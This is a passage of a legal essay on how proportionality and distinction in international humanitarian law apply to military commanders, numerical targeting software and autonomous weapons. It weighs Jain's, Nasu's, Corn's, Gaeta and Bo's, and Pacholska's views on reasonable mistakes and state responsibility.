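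The commander knows more than the reviewer about what forty rockets can do and how much the enemy needs them, and a sensible court would defer to that knowledge. But military training does not teach anyone how many sleeping civilians it is acceptable to kill to save four soldiers. Under the standard, reviewers defer to the commander on both questions, though deference is much harder to justify on the second.

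The standard may also be more permissive than a typical officer would be. Reasonable commanders often disagree about proportionality, as Bohrer notes in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*. If a strike is lawful whenever some reasonable commander would have approved it, the most permissive of them sets the limit. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) gives the example of an attack on a mid-level enemy commander, where it is unclear whether the attacker may accept five, ten or twenty civilian deaths. An attacker can exploit this ambiguity.

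In extreme cases it makes no difference whether officers or civilians judge an attack, because both would condemn it. Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, imagines a commander who attacks an enemy field kitchen inside a school, knowing that the attack will probably kill or wound dozens of children. An article in Just Security takes a similar example from military manuals, the bombing of an isolated fuel tanker in the middle of a densely populated city.

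Civilian reviewers are also biased, because they see the dead neighbours but not the soldiers who survived because rockets were never fired. Luban argues in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law* (2013) that military lawyers and humanitarian lawyers disagree systematically because the former start from military necessity and the latter from human dignity and human rights. A civilian standard would change the starting point, but it would not make the judgement neutral.

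### The case for the commander's view

Corn, a retired US Army lawyer, defends the principle that courts should judge the decision to attack, not its effects. A commander who launches an attack expecting clearly excessive civilian deaths commits a crime even if everyone survives. Corn points out that commanders control their decisions but often cannot control the results. Under a rule based on results, commanders would need perfect accuracy, and an enemy would benefit from hiding behind civilians.

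Corn accepts that deaths and damage are evidence of what the commander intended, but warns against relying on them alone. The Croatian general Ante Gotovina's order to attack the city of Knin with artillery looked like an order to shell the whole city, but his artillery commander testified that they had already chosen military targets there and that he took the order to refer to those. Corn wants courts to consider what the attacker knew about the enemy, what precautions they took, and whether they investigated earlier violations by subordinates.

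This is a good reply to anyone who infers a war crime from photographs of rubble, but it does not justify using the commander's values. The civilian reviewer of the warehouse strike also judged the decision rather than its results, and still disagreed with the commander. The Knin example also illustrates Jain's concern, because the court learned what the order meant from one of the officers who carried it out.

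Nasu's defence is more relevant. During operations, the law guides soldiers, who absorb it through training so that they can act within it almost by reflex. Courts use it to punish the guilty and compensate victims. Nasu fears that these two uses are diverging, so that soldiers obey the law as they learned it and outsiders later condemn them under a stricter version. To prevent this, Nasu argues that reviewers should apply the standard from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, the German general acquitted over the devastation of northern Norway, and ask whether the attacker made an honest judgement under the conditions at the time.

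Nasu criticises the Goldstone Report, a UN inquiry into Israel's 2009 operation in Gaza, for inferring breaches from the results of attacks. The report found strikes on police stations disproportionate because of the number of civilian casualties. Nasu says outsiders struggle to evaluate targeting decisions "without having the benefit of military experiences" and the information the attacker had. This is very close to what Jain calls epistemic privilege, but Jain considers it a problem, while Nasu considers it a reason for caution.

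Another of Nasu's examples suggests that the standard protects armies less than Jain's argument implies. In 2007 Dutch forces bombed a walled residential compound during the battle of Chora in Afghanistan. In 2022 a civil court in The Hague found the bombing indiscriminate, because a reasonable commander could not have classified the compound as a military objective on so little information. Nasu objects that the court in effect required the government to prove that its attack was lawful. Still, civilian judges applied the standard and ruled against the army. They were deciding a question of fact, though, and a court would find it much harder to rule that officers gave civilian lives too little weight.

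Nasu instead recommends looking for patterns, such as repeated attacks without reconnaissance, which outsiders can identify without secret intelligence. The commission that decided war claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia took this approach. The approach accounts for the limits on available evidence, but it does little for a family whose relatives died in a single unexplained strike.

### Numbers instead of judgement

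Vestner, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects artificial intelligence to make the law of targeting more objective. Software needs precise parameters, so armies will have to convert vague legal terms into numbers. The rule that doubtful cases count as civilian, for example, does not specify how much doubt is too much, so an army might program a threshold of 80% certainty. Vestner thinks such thresholds will probably replace the judgement of a reasonable commander, even in decisions that people make without software.

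Armies already use computers to estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, and the model Vestner describes also assigns numerical weights to civilian harm and military advantage. In the warehouse case, suppose an army gives the advantage six points, four for the soldiers saved and two for the disruption to supplies. If each of the four expected civilian deaths counts as one point, the harm totals four and the software approves the strike, but at two points each the harm totals eight and the software rejects it.

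The software would give the same answer every time, unlike commanders. But in practice the army would have to decide whether a civilian death counts as one point or two, so the value judgement would move from the officer in the field to the officials who set the weights. Similarly, if the software's estimates are accurate, one in five of the people it identifies as combatants with exactly 80% certainty will be civilians, and whether that is acceptable is also a value judgement.

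Numbers could nevertheless make review easier, because a court can read a weight in a program and compare it across hundreds of strikes, but can only guess at how a commander weighed lives. Such review depends on states disclosing the figures, and Nasu notes that many prohibit unauthorised sharing of military intelligence. Vestner also concedes that states may avoid agreeing on common thresholds because they want to keep their freedom of action.

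Dorsey (2025) stresses in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that attackers must fulfil the duty of constant care and take all required precautions before and during any proportionality assessment. A numerical limit could undermine this if staff treat any forecast of harm below it as approved and stop looking for ways to reduce the harm. Geairon (2026) reports in *Deciding under algorithms* that armies now use AI mainly in planning and targeting, before the use of force. This increases the danger, because a commander may receive the score before forming a view.

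### Asking more of armies

Jain accepts that rules on war work only if states find them acceptable, but thinks that concern for what armies consider practicable has displaced every other concern. Jain argues that new rules and stronger enforcement would not help, because the same concern would distort them. Jain instead wants an approach that asserts the interests of humanity aggressively and does not "pre-emptively censor itself" to suit the military. Jain does not say in the interview what rules would result. Proportionality could be judged by how a civilian would weigh lives, or states could be required to justify their strikes with evidence, as the Dutch court required.

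The obvious objection is that states would ignore such a law. Schmitt and Widmar, in *On target* (2014), warn that upsetting the balance between necessity and humanity could endanger innocent people and weaken states' support for IHL. Jain replies that although humanitarian law depends on the cooperation of armies, armies also need humanitarian approval to make their wars look legitimate, and that lawyers can use this need to demand more.

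The objection has little force for governments that already ignore the rules. Nasu cites Russia's indiscriminate attacks on civilians in Ukraine, which the existing, more lenient law did not prevent. The objection matters more for armies that obey the present rules and might stop if the rules became much stricter. Many of these armies care about the approval of allies, courts and voters, so the pressure Jain relies on exists. But if humanity is a fig leaf, they already get that approval while giving up little. To make approval harder to get, humanitarian lawyers would have to condemn strikes that the present law allows, and the public would have to listen to them rather than to the army's own lawyers.

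The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a partial test of this argument, because it took away a weapon that many armies found useful. More than 160 states joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack. States will sometimes accept a humanitarian rule that limits them militarily, but some will abandon it when they expect to need the banned weapon.

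## Whether a reasonable mistake breaks the law (2023 to 2026)

Jain responds to the responsibility gap by holding the belligerent responsible, but a belligerent is responsible only if it has broken a rule. In an article for the *Journal of International Criminal Justice* (volume 21, issue 5), Jain argues that some attacks on civilians break no rule, because a force that hits a prohibited target through an honest and reasonable mistake has not breached the ban on attacking civilians.

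The article is part of a special issue on responsibility for autonomous weapons, which grew out of the Geneva project Jain had worked on under Paola Gaeta. Gaeta edited the issue with Marta Bo, another researcher on the project. In their *Introduction*, they describe Jain's thesis as a general one about targeting, which Jain applies to both autonomous weapons and software that supports human decisions. They add in a footnote that the thesis does not fully convince them.

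The idea goes back to the 2021 chapter, where Jain wrote that a belligerent can breach IHL through its soldiers' carelessness if their error was unreasonable. This implies that a reasonable error is not a breach. But the same chapter mentions a soldier who has no reason to doubt a system and is nevertheless "implicated in a breach of IHL". The two passages are consistent if somebody else was careless, such as the officers who tested the system. If nobody was careless, there was no breach under the later thesis.

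### Results and efforts

Lawyers in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe distinguish two kinds of obligation. An obligation of result requires a state to guarantee an outcome, while an obligation of conduct, which Gaeta and Bo call an obligation of means, requires only its best efforts. A courier who promises delivery by Friday breaks the promise if the parcel arrives on Saturday, however carefully they drove. A surgeon who operates with proper care has met the obligation to the patient, even if the patient dies.

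The duty to verify a target is an obligation of conduct, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires only what is feasible. The dispute is about the ban on attacking civilians, under which they "shall not be the object of attack". Suppose again that the bomb killed nine people sheltering in the grain warehouse after the rockets had gone, and that recent drone footage had given the commander no reason to expect this. If the ban is an obligation of result, the state has breached it even though the commander was not careless. On Jain's reading, neither the commander nor the state acted unlawfully.

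The wording can support either side. In a brief about the shooting-down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, the lawyers Marko Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah argued that directing an attack at someone implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake could negate. It is also natural to say that the commander's object was a rocket store, whatever the building turned out to contain. On the other side, the Protocol's list of grave breaches covers attacks on civilians committed "wilfully", a word missing from the basic ban. The proportionality rule also supports this reading. It uses the word "expected", so the drafters knew how to make a rule depend on what the attacker could foresee, but they did not do so when they prohibited attacks on civilians.

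### What states and courts have done

According to Gaeta and Bo, Jain draws the thesis from international practice. Pacholska reached a similar conclusion about a year earlier in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), and the examples that follow are Pacholska's.

In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of very few bodies ever asked to decide whether states had breached IHL, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but saw no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London, ruling on arms sales to Saudi Arabia, described the principle of distinction as a prohibition on intentional attacks against civilians. Under New Zealand's military manual, a commander who attacks a civilian building does not act unlawfully if they honestly believed it was a lawful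 target. The American manual requires commanders to act in good faith and base their judgement on the available information. Israel argued in 2009 that the commander's intent is critical to any review of whether an attack complied with the principle of distinction.

Pacholska calls this support modest and concedes that the High Court may not have needed its remark to decide the case. The Eritrean shells may have damaged property near military targets, in which case the commission was not dealing with mistaken targets.

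Most of the examples also support a more lenient rule than Jain's. If the law prohibits only intentional attacks, a careless commander who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks has not breached the ban either. Jain's rule requires the mistake to be reasonable as well as honest, but the passage from New Zealand's manual requires only honesty.

The American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 fits Jain's version better. The attackers had mistaken the hospital for a building under Taliban control. Pacholska cites the American military's investigation to show that lawyers commonly treat an unintended attack on civilians as a breach of distinction if the attacker failed to take feasible precautions.

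Milanovic also argues that states do not seem to regard reasonable mistakes as violations, because they often compensate the victims of mistaken attacks *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour and without admitting legal responsibility. Pacholska finds this argument "feeble" because states pay for obvious violations in the same way, as the United States did after Kunduz.

### The editors' objection

Gaeta and Bo prefer what they call the traditional reading, that the ban is an obligation of result with certain exceptions. The treaty expressly allows attacks on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, and attacks on military targets that may also harm civilians, but it contains no exception for mistakes. The editors think the ban should be read broadly apart from these exceptions, because the rules are meant to give the victims of war the greatest possible protection. They also note that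 the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the standard statement of when a state is responsible for a wrong, do not include error among the circumstances that excuse a state.

Jain has a good reply to the last point. The Commission's list contains excuses for conduct that would otherwise be a breach, but Jain claims that a reasonable mistake is not a breach in the first place. If so, a state that makes one needs no excuse, and it does not matter that error is missing from the list. According to the Commission's own commentary, which Pacholska quotes, whether a state's intention matters depends on the rule in question.

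The argument from the text is harder to answer. Later practice can affect a treaty's interpretation if it shows that the parties agree on the meaning, but a few manuals and official statements are weak evidence of agreement among more than 170 parties. Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, so their positions count only towards customary law. Pacholska, however, found no apparent practice of states rejecting the lenient reading.

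Practice cannot rebut the argument from purpose. If armies' manuals determine what the ban means, the people who carry out attacks decide how much protection civilians get. Jain criticises a similar deference to military judgement in the thesis, though a lawyer can consistently describe the law one way and wish it were different.

### Twenty wrongful attacks

Suppose an army uses software to identify enemy fighters and, following its recommendations, makes 1,000 attacks, each on one person. Tests have shown that the software is wrong 2% of the time. Twenty of the people attacked turn out to be civilians who had taken no part in the fighting.

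The army has breached the ban twenty times on the editors' reading, but on Jain's, whether it has breached the ban depends on whether the mistakes were reasonable. An officer considering a single target sees a 98% chance that the person is a fighter. The officer must treat the person as a civilian in case of doubt, but Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that this rule applies only to "substantial doubt". Many reasonable commanders would attack at those odds, so each of the twenty strikes, taken alone, looks like a reasonable mistake.

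The general who approved the whole campaign is in a different position. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack passes 50% at the thirty-fifth strike and is practically 100% by the thousandth. A mistake is a false belief, and the general had no false belief about the campaign as a whole. The tests predicted about twenty attacks on civilians, there were twenty, and the general didn't know only which strikes they would be.

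The campaign may still have been lawful. Every way of identifying targets has an error rate, and a rule against using any method with a known rate would give armies a reason not to measure it. Wood (2025) argues more generally that critics who think autonomous weapons cannot comply with the principle of distinction have misunderstood what it requires. But the army cannot treat the 2% as bad luck once the general knows the rate, because whether the mistakes are reasonable then depends largely on what the army could have done to reduce it.

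Suppose an analyst could have caught fifteen of the twenty errors by comparing each recommendation with recent footage. If the army skipped this check, it failed to take a feasible precaution, so its mistakes were arguably unreasonable and there were twenty breaches on both readings. If it did the check and cancelled those fifteen attacks, five civilians would still have been attacked. The editors would count five breaches, and Jain would probably count none. The two readings therefore disagree only about the attacks on civilians that still happen after an army has done everything it reasonably could to prevent them.

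Pacholska makes a similar comparison, imagining a gun system that guards a military base. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee from an armed group after dark and approach the base, ignoring its lights and audio warnings. In one version, the system flags them as a threat, human sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander orders fire. Assuming that no other precaution was feasible, this is an honest and reasonable mistake, and Pacholska thinks it defensible to say that there was no breach. In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires without separate confirmation. The army has not done everything feasible to verify the target, so it breaches both distinction and the duty to take precautions. The sentries' check makes the first attack lawful even though it failed. This follows from treating the ban as an obligation of conduct, though it is a strange result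 from the point of view of the villagers, who die either way.

### What an average hides

The 2% may also be a poor guide to any particular attack. The software might make 4 errors in 900 attacks in open country and 16 in 100 attacks in towns. A commander who knew only the average might think it reasonable to use the software in a town, but would hardly think so after seeing the breakdown. A commander who never asked for the breakdown would have trouble calling the resulting mistakes reasonable. According to *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, a weapon's reliability should be judged for a particular task and a particular user.

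In its March 2026 position paper, the ICRC treats context-specific human assessments as a requirement of IHL. In the example, this requirement would prevent a commander from relying on the overall 2% when sending the system into a town.

Errors may also be connected. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that a flaw in one system's software is likely to exist in every identical system. If the software mistakes farmers with long tools for riflemen, all twenty errors might occur during one harvest. The first few might be reasonable mistakes, but later ones would not be once the army knew, or should have known, about the earlier ones.

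Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, makes the related point that mistakes come in linked series to which both people and machines contribute. The essay replies to Heller's (2023) article on the idea of "the human" in criticism of autonomous weapons, and challenges the claim that such weapons will identify targets with unprecedented accuracy compared with humans. That claim matters here because an army could defend the 2% by showing that its soldiers are wrong 5% of the time. But soldiers choose the data, the area and the threshold at which the software recommends an attack, and an analyst may approve a bad recommendation because it came from a machine, so it is unclear whether a measured error rate belongs to the people or the machine. Bo also denies that gaps in accountability for such mistakes are inevitable. If people contribute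 to an error at several stages, a court could examine several decisions.

### Who answers for a reasonable mistake

Taken together, Jain's works imply that some attacks are nobody's responsibility. The ICC may be able to convict if a reasonable commander must have known that the target was civilian, and the belligerent is responsible if a reasonable commander should have known. But if a reasonable commander could have made the same mistake, there is neither a crime nor a breach. A belligerent is therefore still responsible for the careless soldier in the responsibility gap, but not for the five attacks that remained after the army had checked its targets.

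Pacholska accepts this consequence and says that the gap comes from IHL, not from artificial intelligence, since the same mistake could begin with a human sentry. Rules that attribute a machine's conduct to a state do not close the gap, because they establish who acted, but a state is responsible only if the act was also a breach. Gaeta argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon is always the act of its user and of the state whose forces the user belongs to, even when the weapon strikes something the user did not intend. Pacholska suggests that future, fully autonomous weapons could count as agents of the state.

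On the editors' reading, by contrast, the state would owe reparation for all five attacks unless it had an excuse. Gaeta thinks the only possible excuse is *force majeure*, which covers irresistible forces and unforeseen events that make it impossible to comply. She doubts that a state could easily meet its conditions. An army that had measured its error rate would struggle to show that the errors were unforeseen.

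Jain's reading also makes careless attacks harder to prove. Under an obligation of result, a family would need to show that the state's forces had attacked a civilian. Under Jain's reading, what the commander knew and which checks were feasible would also matter, and the army usually keeps that information secret. Gaeta warns that if the targeting rules depend on a state of mind, violations will be even harder to establish when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. A court could reduce the problem by making the government justify the strike, as the Dutch court did in the Chora case.

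In Jain's favour, it seems harsh to say that an army broke the law when it did everything it reasonably could. But holding a state responsible does not have to mean that anyone deserves blame. It can simply mean that the state must compensate the people it attacked by mistake, because it chose to use the software and gained from the other 980 attacks. Holding the state responsible would also give it a reason to keep improving the software. If the army reduced its five remaining errors to two, it would commit three fewer breaches on the editors' reading, but on Jain's it would gain no legal benefit until better software had made five errors look careless.
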